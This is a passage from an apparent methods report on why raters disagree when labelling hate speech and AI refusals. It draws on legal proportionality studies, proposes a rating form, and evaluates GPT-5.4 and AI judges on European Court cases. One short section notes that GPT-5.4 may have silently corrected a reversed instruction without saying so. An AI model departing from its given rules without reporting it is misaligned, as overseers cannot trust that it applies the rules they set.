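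Rarity partly explains the low kappa. Suppose two raters catch every obvious scam, and each also mistakenly flags a different 1% of all tweets. Kappa is 0.32 if obvious scams make up 0.5% of tweets and 0.82 if they make up 5%, even though the raters make mistakes at the same rate.

Tonneau and colleagues add that scams are harder to label consistently. This is probably because raters can recognize adult content from the words, while identifying a scam requires judging whether the sender means to deceive. Questions about refusals vary in the same way, since raters can see whether reply B reproduces propaganda but must judge whether a recruiter would benefit from it.

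The question about violence was easier to answer because it asked about something fairly explicit, such as a call for physical harm. Raters also answered it only for tweets that a majority had already called hateful, so they never had to decide whether a borderline insult was violent hate. The figures for violence are also the least certain, because each language sample had only 84 to 314 tweets that a majority had called hateful.

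Agreement also depends on how extreme a post is. *Annotating for Hate Speech* (Assimakopoulos, Vella Muskat and colleagues, 2020), which proposes a multi-level scheme for annotating Maltese newspaper comments, cites research in which raters agreed more at both ends of a four-point hatefulness scale than in the middle. The experts who set limits on civilian deaths in wartime showed a similar pattern.

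### Why older figures range from 0.19 to 0.98

In 2021, Rahman and colleagues reviewed earlier datasets and found kappas ranging from 0.19 to 0.98. The lowest is a Fleiss' kappa for Facebook comments that raters sorted into strong hate, weak hate and no hate. The highest is a Cohen's kappa for a yes-or-no decision about posts that mix Hindi and English. More complex schemes typically produce lower agreement, so the two figures are not a direct comparison of how reliable the teams were.

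When annotators give one answer much more often than the other, agreement coefficients can be hard to compare, even within one project. For *HateModerate* (2023), annotators checked whether example posts matched moderation guidelines. They agreed on 90% of the hateful examples and 91% of the non-hateful ones, but Krippendorff's alpha was 0.52 for the hateful examples and 0.81 for the non-hateful ones.

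The way researchers choose posts also affects agreement. *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of datasets in African languages, reports kappas from 0.46 to 0.81, with chance agreement fixed in advance. It suggests that the highest values, for Kinyarwanda and Twi, may be high because collectors picked only tweets that looked abusive or hateful. *HateDay* (2024), an earlier paper on the Twitter audit's labelling project, reports that raters practised on posts from existing hate speech datasets until their alpha reached 0.7. On the actual tweets, kappa was 0.50. A team that trains its raters on clear examples should expect a similar drop.

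Raters can agree well with one another and still disagree with another team's labels. The raters for *Explain the Flag* (2026) relabelled posts from existing datasets and reached an alpha of 0.54 in English, 0.65 in Greek and 0.74 in French, but their agreement with the original labels was generally low, especially in French. The original French dataset seems to have used a narrower definition of hate speech, so both teams may have applied their own definitions consistently.

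### Legal experts and prosecutable tweets

*Hate Speech According to the Law* (Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2024) tested whether legal knowledge helps raters agree, using 100 English tweets that crowd workers had already labelled as hateful. Three experts judged whether each tweet was prosecutable under Greek, Italian and UK law. They were a doctoral candidate in criminal law, a master's student in criminology, and a person with a master's degree in European law. They spent about three hours studying the laws and seven judging the tweets.

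| Law | Average Cohen's kappa | All three said prosecutable | Experts split | None said prosecutable | Agreement between pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | 0.19 | 4 | 48 | 48 | 68% |
| Italian | 0.42 | 9 | 33 | 58 | 78% |
| UK | 0.43 | 8 | 33 | 59 | 78% |

The last column is calculated from the three before it. The experts disagreed on a third of the tweets under two of the laws and on almost half under the other. With 100 tweets, the margin of error on a single pair's kappa is about ±0.2, so the lower figure for Greek law suggests weaker agreement but doesn't establish it.

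Korre and colleagues explain that a tweet was prosecutable only if it incited violence against people because of a characteristic such as race or religion. This was hard to judge from a short text without context. One tweet read "Deport them all! #BuildThatWall". Two experts thought that a call for deportation did not necessarily reflect racial motives. The third judged the tweet prosecutable after considering when it appeared, the political climate and the reference to a wall on the US–Mexico border. Korre and colleagues don't treat either reading as wrong, and conclude that the guidelines should have specified whether to consider political context.

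Under all three laws, the criminology student and the European law graduate agreed with each other more than either did with the criminal law specialist. A majority vote would therefore have tended to overrule the person with the most relevant training. The specialist wasn't necessarily right, but this is a reason to check who gave a minority label before discarding it.

German prosecutors agreed more than Korre's experts did. In *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech*, Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues (2020) asked prosecutors from a cybercrime centre which of 156 invented posts were punishable under the German criminal code, and describe the prosecutors' agreement as high. Lay people who had only the text of the law agreed very little. The prosecutors worked in the same office with a law they used professionally, whereas Korre's experts had different backgrounds and judged tweets under the laws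 of three countries. The prosecutors also didn't have to decipher real hashtags and slang. Shared practice with one set of rules may therefore matter more than general legal education, although the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

### Four sources of disagreement

Some disagreement comes from carelessness. Rahman and colleagues warn that untrained crowd workers tend towards "keyword-spotting", labelling a post as hateful because it contains a certain word. A rater who prefers refusal whenever she sees the name of a banned group makes the same mistake. To catch inattentive raters, Tonneau and colleagues hid four posts with known answers in every batch of 2,500 tweets and returned the whole batch if a rater missed one. Raters should have flagged all four, so the check would not have caught someone who flagged far too many posts.

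Unclear rules make even careful raters disagree. In Rahman and colleagues' pilot, many raters labelled pornographic tweets as hateful, so the team added an explicit instruction not to. Some raters still did, which shows that clearer rules don't eliminate careless labelling.

Raters may also lack facts that would settle the question. The Twitter raters saw only text, and the meaning of many posts depends on who wrote them and why. Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, found that Reddit's volunteer moderators disputed one in seven moderation cases. These often involved trolling or brigading (coordinated disruption by a group of users), where moderators can't directly see the user's intent. Raters can't directly see the teacher's intent either.

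The remaining disagreement comes from values and identity. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (Sang and Stanton, 2021) reviews research linking judgments of hate speech to gender, ethnicity, racial attitudes and how much people value free speech. In one experiment it describes, people with stronger anti-Black prejudice tended to invoke free speech when the target was Black, while people with little prejudice gave speech less protection when the target was Black than when the target was white. So the weight people give to free expression can depend on who is under attack. The less prejudiced group might defend the difference by pointing to the greater harm to a vulnerable minority. Whoever writes a labelling guideline has to decide whether that harm counts as a relevant difference between otherwise similar cases.

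Disagreement between groups of raters can also reflect differences in knowledge. Rahman and colleagues cite evidence that raters unfamiliar with African American English are more likely to label posts in that dialect as racist. This disagreement is at least partly due to missing context, which a rater who knows the dialect could supply.

A team can find out why raters disagree by changing one thing at a time on disputed requests. If raters change their answers when they look again, the cause was probably carelessness or guessing. If they converge after someone clarifies the rule or supplies a missing fact, the unclear rule or missing fact caused the disagreement. Disagreement that remains after these steps probably reflects different values, and more quality control won't remove it.

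### Asking for a view or imposing a rule

Whether a team should try to remove disagreement about values depends on what the labels are for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two styles of instruction. Descriptive instructions invite raters to give their own views, so the labels work like a detailed opinion survey. Prescriptive instructions ask raters to apply the one view set out in the guideline, whether or not they share it.

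In one experiment, 60 people, randomly split into three groups of 20, all labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 74% | 0.20 |
| Whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |
| The same question, with only a short definition | 73% | 0.15 |

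The figures imply that chance agreement was between 67% and 71% in all three groups, so skewed answers don't explain the higher kappa. Raters with detailed guidelines disagreed much less often. The short definition made no visible difference, and raters who were given it tended to disagree about the same tweets as raters who gave personal views. Sang and Stanton report a similar result from another experiment, in which showing raters Twitter's definition shifted their opinions partway towards it but left alpha at 0.29.

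Raters labelling proportionality will probably rely on their own views if they receive only one-line definitions of suitability, necessity and balancing, because these are closer to the short definition than to the detailed guidelines.

Disagreement also means different things under the two styles. Under prescriptive instructions, it means that someone misapplied the guideline or that the guideline has a gap. Under descriptive instructions, it may be what the project wanted to find. Röttger and colleagues argue that kappa then measures at best how subjective the task is and can't serve as a quality score. A majority vote would also hide the minority views that the project is meant to record. Surveying views also takes many raters. Röttger and colleagues cite a project that collected opinions from 641 people but could cover only 15 posts.

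Companies with a policy to enforce usually need prescriptive labels. Raters will then consistently reproduce any mistake in the policy, but because the policy is written down, outsiders can read it and object.

A company could reasonably use both styles in one project. It could give raters prescriptive instructions for the earlier steps, survey users separately on how they weigh access against protection, and write the result into the guideline for balancing. The worst option is to leave the style unstated, because some raters will apply the company's priorities and others their own, and nobody can tell from the labels which priorities a rater applied.

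### How moderation differs from judging

Moderators have far less time than judges. In a simulation, Tonneau and colleagues assumed that moderators review 100 tweets an hour, or one every 36 seconds, and thought that platforms probably work faster. Korre's experts took about four minutes to judge each tweet under three laws. The European Court of Human Rights can take years to decide a complaint. More time should reduce careless mistakes, but it can also create disagreement, because it lets a judge find considerations that a hurried rater would miss.

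Judges usually have to publish reasons, while most raters record only a label. Writing reasons probably discourages arbitrary decisions. It also lets readers see why two judges disagreed. We know what divided the experts over #BuildThatWall because they had a space for comments, which the researchers used to identify ambiguous cases.

Precedent makes judges more likely to follow earlier decisions. European Union law requires states to punish incitement to hatred but doesn't define the term in detail. Zufall and colleagues therefore took their raters' definitions from German case law, under which incitement must go beyond mere rejection or contempt. Moderation guidelines can guide raters in a similar way. A set that leaked from Facebook in 2021 ran to 300 pages. However, unlike case law, which develops from problems that have already occurred, guidelines require their writers to anticipate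 problems. A labelling team could imitate case law by adding each disputed request to its guidelines once someone has settled it.

Appeals correct some inconsistent judgments and bring lower courts into line over time. Labelling projects more often take a majority vote, which settles the label without explaining to the outvoted rater what she got wrong. The Twitter audit had a kind of appeal, since its lead author reviewed every tweet that at least one rater had called hateful. But this review could not catch hateful tweets that all three raters had missed, and it made the final hate labels depend heavily on one person's reading of the policy.

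The largest difference between the raters and courts is the cases they see. On average, 0.29% of the randomly sampled tweets were hateful, so most of the raters' decisions were easy, whereas courts, especially the Grand Chamber, see mainly contested cases.

### Why the raw rates mislead

*Venire* (2024) reports that only two studies had tried to measure directly how often Reddit moderators disagree, and that they found rates of 23% and 13%. In the two Grand Chamber cases on freedom of expression, 49% of the pairs of judges disagreed in the Bosnian case and 22% in *Bédat*. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that volunteer moderators are at least as consistent as senior judges.

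The mix of cases alone could produce that result. Suppose a group of raters agrees 99% of the time on easy cases and 55% of the time on hard ones. They would disagree on about 3% of cases overall if 95% of the cases were easy, but on 45% if all of them were hard. Correcting for chance agreement with kappa doesn't solve this, because kappa also depends on the mix of cases.

Other differences affect the comparison in the opposite direction. Deliberation may hide some of the judges' disagreement, whereas raters in an experiment answer alone. Raters' disagreement can also be higher outside experiments. When the two Reddit studies compared moderators' answers with what had happened to the comments, the mismatch was 28% in one and 26% in the other. Nobody knows how large each of these effects is, so subtracting one disagreement rate from the other would not show who applies rules more consistently.

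A fair comparison would give judges and moderators the same posts, rule and facts, and have each person answer alone. Until someone runs that comparison, a labelling team can learn more by comparing its raters' agreement on routine requests with their agreement on contested ones. If raters agree on 95% of routine refusals and 60% of contested ones, the 60% is the figure to compare with agreement among judges on a divided court.

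## Splitting the test into separate questions

If raters agree on only 60% of contested refusals, an obvious remedy is to ask them about each step separately. This shows which steps two raters disagree on, but it may not make their verdicts agree more often. The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers scored the same lawyers' answers in three ways.

### Three verdicts from each lawyer

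In *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon gave 331 Israeli legal experts a military plan to kill suspected terrorists in Gaza. About half the experts were law graduates studying for a master's degree, and the rest worked in the public and private sectors. Each expert read one of 16 versions of the plan, chosen at random. Each version paired one of four goals with one of four levels of risk to people's rights.

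The experts then answered four yes-or-no questions, which correspond in order to legitimate aim, suitability, necessity and balancing. Was the goal worthy? Was the plan "adequate and effective" for achieving it? Was it "a practical means to achieve the goal with minimal infringements of human rights"? Was the expected advantage in adequate proportion to the expected infringement? Finally, the experts rated the plan's overall proportionality from 1 to 6, knowing that 4 or more meant "proportional".

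| Verdict | What counted as approval | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing alone | Yes to the fourth question | 75.9% |
| Full test | Yes to all four questions | 45.2% |
| Overall rating | A rating of 4, 5 or 6 | 80.3% |

These rates are a statistical model's estimates for an average respondent, and one of them is probably a misprint. The article reports that approval fell by 24.0 percentage points between balancing alone and the full test, which would put the full test at 51.9%, but the printed rates differ by 30.7 points. The experiment's online appendix, *Empirical Analysis of Proportionality Judgment*, gives separate estimates for the two halves of the sample. Applied to the 75.9%, they produce about 55% and 47%, both above the printed 45.2%, so that rate is more likely to be the mistake. The findings below hold whether the full-test rate is 45.2% or 51.9%.

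Some drop was inevitable, because a plan can't pass all four questions more often than it passes the last one. The overall rating is more surprising, because the experts gave it immediately after answering the four questions, yet at least 28% of them called the plan proportional overall after answering no to one or more steps (35% if the printed rate is right). Between 32% and 40% of those who approved the balance had also answered no at an earlier step.

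Under the full legal test, all of those plans were disproportionate. The researchers suggest that the experts may have treated balancing as the deciding question. If so, a holistic judgment may be little more than a balancing judgment, and a labelling team that switches from holistic to split judgments should expect many more "not justified" labels, even if no rater's views have changed.

### No better on facts or politics

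The researchers had expected verdicts under the full test to depend more on the facts and less on politics. They first checked which facts affected the verdicts.

| Change to the plan | Change in approval (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The goal is prevention, not punishment | +20.0 |
| The attack to be prevented is more severe | −1.2 |
| The targets are more senior | +7.6 |
| The description rules out capturing the targets | +13.6 |
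| The targets' car is outside the city | +23.7 |
| The targets are on a motorcycle, not in a car | +1.9 |

Only a preventive goal and a location outside the city had effects clearly larger than chance would produce. Verdicts were slightly less responsive to such changes under the full test than under balancing alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Politics had a large effect. In the model, approval across the three measures was 90.9% among hawks, 78.1% in the political centre and 52.1% among doves. The gap between hawks and doves was slightly wider under the full test than under balancing alone, but the difference was only borderline statistically significant. The gap was also wider for the overall rating. This may be because a longer test gives doubtful doves more chances to answer no.

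Hawks and doves nevertheless reacted to the facts in much the same way. Both approved more plans when the risk to bystanders fell, but their baseline approval rates differed. Splitting the test can't remove this kind of difference, because both groups already understand the steps. They would need something that aligns their baselines, such as a set of decided examples.

Every expert answered every question, so the experiment compares three ways of scoring the same answers and is not a randomised test of splitting. The experts all went through the steps before giving an overall rating, and people who see only the overall question might answer it differently. The researchers similarly note that experts might have answered the balancing question more strictly if they had known that the whole decision rested on it. They also caution that policy preferences may matter less on subjects less charged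 than counter-terrorism in Israel.

The article doesn't report how often experts agreed with each other, but its approval rates give a rough lower limit. Two experts chosen at random and given the same plan would match on at least 68% of overall ratings. For the full test, the lower limit is only about 50%, because the approval rate is close to half. The more approval varied between plans, the higher actual agreement would be.

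The researchers also found no sign that the weight experts gave to the goal depended on how severe the infringement was, or that the weight they gave to severity depended on the goal. This mildly supports having raters grade the teacher's loss and the extra protection separately. But with only about 21 experts per version, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

### A more encouraging pilot in Malta

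Assimakopoulos and colleagues divided 24 people, mostly academics and students, into two groups of 12 with a similar mix of ages and genders. Both groups read the same 15 online comments. One group read the definition of hate speech in Malta's Criminal Code and decided whether each comment met it.

The other group recorded whether a comment's attitude was positive, negative or neutral, whether the comment targeted an individual or a group, and how it expressed that attitude, for instance through an insult, a stereotype, a suggestion or a threat. The researchers then used these answers to classify the comment, so group members never had to decide what hate speech was. The researchers counted a comment as hate speech if it was negative, targeted a minority or one of its members, and contained a suggestion or a threat.

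Raw agreement was 76.8% with the single question and 84.6% with the multi-level scheme. The researchers report that Fleiss' kappa rose from 0.54 to 0.69, which they describe as a rise from moderate to substantial agreement. They also report values of 0.48 and 0.58 for a kappa with chance agreement fixed in advance, but the two rows of the table seem to be swapped. With two possible answers, the fixed-chance kappa is twice the raw agreement minus one, which gives 0.54 and 0.69. Fleiss' kappa therefore probably rose from 0.48 to 0.58, and both values count as moderate agreement.

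With only 15 comments, the improvement could be luck. When 12 raters split evenly on a comment, 45% of the pairs of raters agree. If two comments went from an even split to unanimity, average agreement would rise by 7.3 percentage points, nearly the whole difference between the groups.

The groups also used different definitions. One applied a legal text, while the other group's verdicts came from the researchers' own rule, which seems to have been narrower. If fewer than half the comments counted as hate speech in each group, the corrected kappas imply that about a third did with the single question and about a quarter with the multi-level scheme. Better instructions can also raise agreement without splitting the test, as detailed guidelines did in Röttger and colleagues' experiment.

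The idea behind the scheme is still sensible, because people should find it easier to agree on whether a comment contains a threat than on whether it is hate speech, a term they define differently. But some plain questions were also difficult. Participants agreed much less about how a comment expressed its attitude than about what the attitude was or whom it targeted. Some also admitted that they were tempted to call a comment negative because they disagreed with it.

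A labelling team could copy this approach for some parts of the proportionality test. For example, raters could record whether reply B contains a message that a recruiter could send unchanged and leave the team to decide what follows from that. It won't work for balancing, where the question is itself the contested judgment. Asking that question separately leaves raters just as much to disagree about.

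### Moving disagreement from one question to another

Splitting a test can also make some questions look more reliable without reducing overall disagreement. Levi and colleagues showed this with their news sentences, which annotators had marked for three plot elements. Without changing those labels, the researchers then tried all 127 ways of sorting the possible combinations of elements into two groups, treating the choice of group as a first question and the individual elements as a second.

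In the split described earlier, where the first question was whether a sentence contained any plot element, kappa was 0.70 on that question and 0.83 on the elements. When the first question was whether the sentence contained exactly one element, kappa was 0.57 on that question and 0.90 on the elements. Both results came from the same labels by the same people, but a team that looked only at the later answers would prefer the second split.

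Levi and colleagues also warn against fixing a split before labelling starts, because the sources of disagreement may become visible only once people have begun, and the designers' preconceptions can bias the data. In one of their examples, annotators disagreed about whether merely mentioning a computer hack counted as a plot event, which a rule could settle. In another, they disagreed about whether the word "rebranding" implied that a company was solving a problem, and no general rule would have helped. A labelling team could begin by collecting holistic judgments with brief reasons, then write separate questions for the points on which its raters disagree.

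It seems possible to teach people to identify which step an argument belongs to. The six law students who labelled European Court judgments for Habernal and colleagues received short definitions with examples from real judgments. In the first round, their alpha was in the 0.70s. After the team discussed the disagreements and revised the guidelines, alpha was mostly in the 0.80s, with a few drops of around 0.2. Practice may explain some of this improvement.

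However, the students decided only whether a passage was about necessity, not whether the measure was necessary. Fewer than one in five of the passages they labelled concerned any step of the proportionality test, so the alphas mainly reflect other kinds of argument. Checking whether a step is present can also be too easy to be informative. Raina and colleagues' law students agreed 97% of the time on whether a model's analysis included each step, but kappa was only 0.14 because the steps were nearly always present.

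People can learn to give holistic judgments consistently too. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025) reports that trained research assistants reached sufficient agreement on whether a court decision was formalistic overall. The assistants also labeled individual types of argument. The paper measures agreement on the overall label with Cohen's kappa, and agreement on the argument types with a version of alpha that also accounts for where each passage begins and ends. Comparing the two coefficients therefore can't show which task the assistants did more consistently.

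Raters can answer a separate question more easily if it refers to a list. Zufall and colleagues turned the European Union's law on hate speech into a sequence of yes-or-no decisions, which Korre and colleagues describe as one of the few attempts of its kind. Raters decide whether a post targets a protected group, and then whether it does so by inciting hatred or violence. The law lists the characteristics that define a protected group, such as race, religion and national origin, so raters can check a post against them. It has no similar list for incitement. A company's policy could also list the kinds of content it forbids, and raters would then judge legality more by checking that list.

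Even raters who follow their own step answers may disagree with each other. Rahman and colleagues' crowd workers gave verdicts that matched their own separate answers about hateful language and its target 94.5% of the time, yet kappa between workers was low. The match rate also overstates their consistency, because most tweets were not hateful. About half of the 274 mismatches were "hateful" verdicts without the necessary language or target, compared with roughly 670 hateful labels in the final dataset. By this rough count, the workers' own answers did not support one "hateful" verdict in six.

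### How small disagreements add up

A refusal passes the test only if it passes every step, so raters who rarely disagree at any one step can still disagree often about the verdict. The effect is easiest to see with two raters who ignore the refusals and guess. Suppose the test has four steps, as in the lawyers' experiment, and each rater passes each step with probability 0.9. They match on a step if both pass it or both fail it:

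0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82

Each rater approves 0.9⁴ = 66% of refusals and rejects the other 34%. They therefore match on the verdict much less often:

0.66² + 0.34² = 0.55

If they instead pass each step at random with probability 0.5, they match on only 50% of step answers. But each approves only 0.5⁴ ≈ 6% of refusals, so they match on 88% of verdicts. They match this often because both reject almost everything at random, not because they share a real consensus.

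The table adds two pairs of raters who do read the refusals. At each step, they answer like the two example pairs used earlier to explain kappa, both of which had 90% raw agreement.

| Raters | Match on a step | Kappa on a step | Refusals each approves | Match on the verdict | Kappa on the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess, mostly "pass" | 82% | 0 | 66% | 55% | 0 |
| Guess, half "pass" | 50% | 0 | 6% | 88% | 0 |
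| Read, mostly "pass" | 90% | 0.44 | 66% | 73% | 0.41 |
| Read, half "pass" | 90% | 0.80 | 6% | 96% | 0.63 |

When readers mostly answer "pass", both approve a refusal 52% of the time (0.85⁴) and both reject it 21% of the time, so they agree on 73% of verdicts. Raw agreement on the verdict can therefore be far lower or somewhat higher than on the steps, depending on how often refusals pass. Kappa is lower for the verdict than for the steps in both cases, though only slightly when most answers are "pass".

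These calculations assume that the steps are independent. In practice, a rater who thinks recruiters would benefit from reply B is likely to favour the refusal at suitability, necessity and balancing. Raters then disagree about the same refusals at several steps, and agreement on the verdict stays closer to the 90% for each step. The lawyers' results show that the effect can still be substantial. Approval would fall from 75.9% to the full test's 45% or 52% if 84% to 88% of those who approved the balance also approved each of the three other steps.

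Removing a decision can therefore improve agreement more than adding a question. If the guideline fixed two of the four steps as passed, agreement between raters who mostly answer "pass" would rise from 73% to 82.5%. Legitimate aim is the best step to fix, because refusals nearly always pass it.

### Writing the questions for the teacher's request

The lawyers' necessity question named no alternatives, and none of their questions included instructions for experts who were unsure. "Adequate and effective" also combines two criteria, so an expert who thought the plan effective but otherwise inadequate had no accurate answer. A form for the teacher's request could avoid these problems.

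| Step | Question | Rule for answering |
|---|---|---|
| Legality | Does the policy forbid explaining recruitment methods to this user? | Copy the words you rely on. If both readings are reasonable, answer no. |
| Legitimate aim | None. The form states the aim: "to protect teenagers from recruitment". | Flag the aim if you think it impermissible. |
| Suitability | Would refusing help to protect teenagers from recruitment? | Answer yes only if you can explain how in one sentence. |
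| Necessity | Would refusing protect teenagers better than every reply on the list? | If not, record which reply protects them equally well. |
| Balancing | Is the extra protection worth the teacher's loss? | Compare the request with the anchor cases. Answer yes, no or neither outweighs. |

A "yes" always favours the refusal, so raters don't have to keep track of which answer helps which side. The form should also use neutral wording, such as "refusing" rather than "censoring" or "keeping the public safe". The judges in van Aaken and Sarel's experiment barely reacted to framing, but most raters don't have their training.

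The form should state important facts directly. In the lawyers' experiment, the severity of the attack to be prevented surprisingly made no difference. The description had indicated severity only by mentioning that a similar attack two weeks earlier had killed more civilians. The researchers suspect that the experts gave this little weight because they knew how random rocket attacks are. For the teacher's request, the form could state how dangerous the group is and what share of users who claim to be teachers are telling the truth. If the company has no evidence for that share, it should label the figure an assumption.

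**Burden of proof.** If raters are unsure about suitability for 30% of refusals and, without a rule, are equally likely to answer yes or no, they will disagree on 15% of all refusals for this reason alone. The form above puts the burden on the company at legality and suitability. At necessity, the guideline should also tell raters to treat a reply as protecting equally well unless they can name something useful it gives a recruiter that he couldn't easily find elsewhere. A company could reverse the burden for categories of requests where a mistake might kill many people, but it should specify them in advance. The choice of rule affects the verdicts as well as the agreement, so anyone who publishes the labels should also publish the rule.

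**Fixed alternatives.** Approval in the lawyers' experiment rose by 13.6 points when the description ruled out capturing the targets. The effect was only marginally significant, but it suggests that some experts had capture in mind when the description didn't mention it. For the teacher, a fixed list could contain reply B, an answer that gives the warning signs without the methods, and a referral to a prevention service with a short explanation. Someone other than the raters should write the list, because a rater who favours the refusal could leave out the strongest alternative to it. Raters could suggest other alternatives in a comment box for the next version of the form, but they wouldn't use them in their current answer.

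Each rater who finds the refusal unnecessary should also record which alternative protects teenagers equally well. If only the referral does, it doesn't follow that reply B was better.

**Anchor cases.** An anchor case is a decided example with reasons, which raters use as a fixed point of comparison. Three might be enough for requests about recruitment:

- A user who says he is a teacher wants messages that would persuade a lonely 15-year-old to join the group, supposedly for a classroom exercise. Refusing is justified.
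- A mother names the group and asks which changes in her son's behaviour should worry her. Refusing is not justified.
- A journalist wants an analysis that quotes the group's recruitment videos at length. The company decides this one and explains why.

The journalist's case is probably the most useful, because raters are likely to agree about the other two without help. The mother's case is meant to stop raters from rejecting every request that names a banned group. There is little direct evidence that anchor cases help. Habernal and colleagues' students had worked examples and reached high agreement, but no comparison group worked without them. A better argument is that the hawks and doves responded to the same facts but started from different levels, and a decided case near the line gives both groups the same starting point. If the company decided that case wrongly, raters will repeat the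 mistake, so the company should keep its reasons with the case and revisit both when raters object.

A rater who stops at legality should record "not reached" for the later steps, and the software should reject blanks. Analysts must keep "not reached" separate from "no" and "can't tell". Suppose 60 of 100 refusals reach balancing and 45 of them pass. The pass rate at that step is 75%, but an analyst who counted "not reached" as "no" would report 45%, which would make raters seem much more concerned about users' losses than they are. If raters answer every step even after a refusal fails legality, the later questions can begin "Suppose the policy did forbid this answer", and the software should store those answers separately from the ones that determine the verdict.

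Raters who see everything at once may choose a reply first and then fill in the steps to match. The annotators in *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* worked through each response in four passes and received information in stages. A refusal form could similarly show the request and the policy first, and reveal reply B only at the necessity step. If a rater goes back and changes an earlier answer, the software should save the revision and keep the original. Frequent revisions after reply B appears would suggest that raters are adjusting the steps to fit a verdict they have already reached.

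The team should test a new form on requests its raters have already labelled, changing one rule at a time. Adding the fixed list alone, for example, would show how much of the disagreement about necessity came from raters imagining different alternatives. Nobody has yet run the randomised trial needed to show whether the finished form produces more consistent verdicts than a single question.

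## Using AI judges to apply and grade the test

An AI judge can do two jobs in a labelling project. It can apply the proportionality test itself, by reading the teacher's request and deciding whether refusing was justified. It can also grade how a rater or another model applied the test, for example by scoring how thoroughly they dealt with necessity. A model may be good at one job and poor at the other. It can correctly flag that an analysis never mentions a milder alternative, yet be unable to judge whether one would have worked. It can also reach the right verdict through reasoning that deserves a low grade.

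### GPT-5.4 on freedom of expression cases

In Raina and colleagues' experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 applied the test to 22 recent Article 10 cases, and the three law students and three AI judges then graded its analyses. For each case, GPT-5.4 received about 5,000 words of facts and national law from the European Court's judgment, along with a list of the precedents the Court had cited. It wrote an analysis and predicted whether the Court had found a violation. This task is easier than deciding a real case, because the Court had already heard both sides and settled the facts.

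GPT-5.4 received three prompts. One called for an analysis by the Court's standards but listed no steps. Another set out a legal expert's four steps: whether there was an interference, whether it was lawful, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether it was "necessary in a democratic society", which covers necessity and balancing together. For the third, GPT-5.4 first derived its own steps from the Court's official guide to Article 10.

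| Prompt | Comprehensiveness, students (1–5) | Comprehensiveness, AI judges (1–5) | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steps | 3.95 | 3.61 | 82% |
| Expert's steps | 4.45 | 4.13 | 77% |
| Steps from the Court's guide | 4.22 | 4.00 | 77% |
| Always answering "violation" | – | – | 77% |

Students and AI judges both rated the analyses about half a point more comprehensive with the expert's steps, but the steps didn't make the predictions more accurate. The difference between 82% and 77% is one case out of 22, and the margin of error on each figure is about ±18 percentage points, so the experiment can't show whether listing the steps helps or harms accuracy. GPT-5.4 was hardly more accurate than always predicting a violation regardless of the facts. Its task may also have been made easier by having some of the judgments in its training data, since roughly half the cases could predate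 the end of that data.

The last instruction in the expert's prompt, as printed in the paper's appendix, is reversed: predict a violation if the restriction was necessary, and no violation if it wasn't. In the one case that the appendix reproduces in full, GPT-5.4 applied the correct logic instead. Either the appendix contains a misprint or the model corrected the instruction without saying so. A labelling team should not rely on such corrections, because a model that corrects an obvious mistake may also change an unusual rule that the company intended.

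Across 60 graded analyses, comprehensiveness was almost unrelated to whether the prediction was correct (a correlation of 0.08). Analyses with correct predictions averaged 4.27 for comprehensiveness, and those with incorrect predictions averaged 4.20. Only a dozen or so predictions were wrong, so a modest relation could have gone undetected. Still, these results give a team no good reason to treat a thorough explanation as evidence that a label is right.

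### What the grades measured

The AI judges agreed with one another on comprehensiveness more than the students did, but their ratings were only weakly related to the students' average. Both groups rated the quality of GPT-5.4's reasoning rather than deciding for themselves whether any restriction was justified, so the results don't show how consistently either group would apply the test.

The students' low alpha (0.09, against 0.41 for the AI judges) is also partly due to scores bunching near the top of the scale. Two students who gave fours and fives at random would always be within one point of each other, but their alpha would be about zero.

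The AI judges' scores were more spread out for the prompt without steps, which can raise alpha. Part of that spread probably came from skipped steps, which scored zero. The AI judges marked 8% of steps as missing with that prompt, and the students marked 4%. If the alpha includes those zeros, some of the AI judges' agreement may come from noticing that a step was missing, which is easier than judging how well GPT-5.4 performed a step.

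The AI judges were, however, slightly less consistent than the students in grading how concise the analyses were, with an alpha of 0.08 compared with 0.11. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored conciseness 0.44 points above the students' average, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored it 0.54 points below. GPT-5.5 was closest to the students' average on both criteria and had the highest correlation with them on comprehensiveness. But 22 cases are too few to pick a best judge, and GPT-5.5 comes from the same developer as the model whose work it graded.

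### Failures at the proportionality step

*Tergek v. Türkiye*, a 2025 judgment, is an example of GPT-5.4's errors. Prison staff withheld 61 pages of internet printouts that a prisoner's wife had posted to him. He said they contained physiotherapy exercises for an injured ankle and material for a real-estate management course. GPT-5.4 wrongly predicted a violation with all three prompts, mainly because the staff had not examined the pages' contents. Two of its analyses also suggested milder measures, such as removing only the problematic pages.

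The European Court found no violation. It accepted that checking large volumes of printouts could overwhelm prison staff, and that printouts, unlike published books, had not been reviewed beforehand and might carry messages from outside. Prisoners also had other ways to obtain publications. Raina and colleagues think that GPT-5.4 lacked the Court's tacit understanding of what makes a prison workable. The two analyses they discuss in detail each scored 2 out of 5 at this step.

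The case also shows that many statements of the necessity step leave unclear whether an alternative's cost counts against it. Reading every page would restrict the prisoner less and might protect the prison equally well, but it would cost the prison far more. GPT-5.4 gave that cost little weight, while the Court gave it a lot. The same question arises for refusals, because having an employee check whether each user is a teacher would be less restrictive than refusing but would hardly be feasible for millions of requests. A labelling guideline should therefore specify whether to count an alternative's cost to the company against it.

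GPT-5.4's answers were also not firm enough. With the expert's steps, it wrote that its findings "strongly" supported calling the measure unlawful, but continued to the later steps instead of stopping. A form that accepts only yes, no or "can't tell" would have required it to choose one of those answers. Other recurring faults were relying on national courts' findings, including some that higher courts had overturned, and predicting violations too readily.

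Students saw the most serious shortcomings in the reasoning at the proportionality step with all three prompts, but the AI judges gave their lowest scores to the legitimate aim step with two of them. If the students were right, a team that relied on the AI judges' grades would have tried to improve the wrong step.

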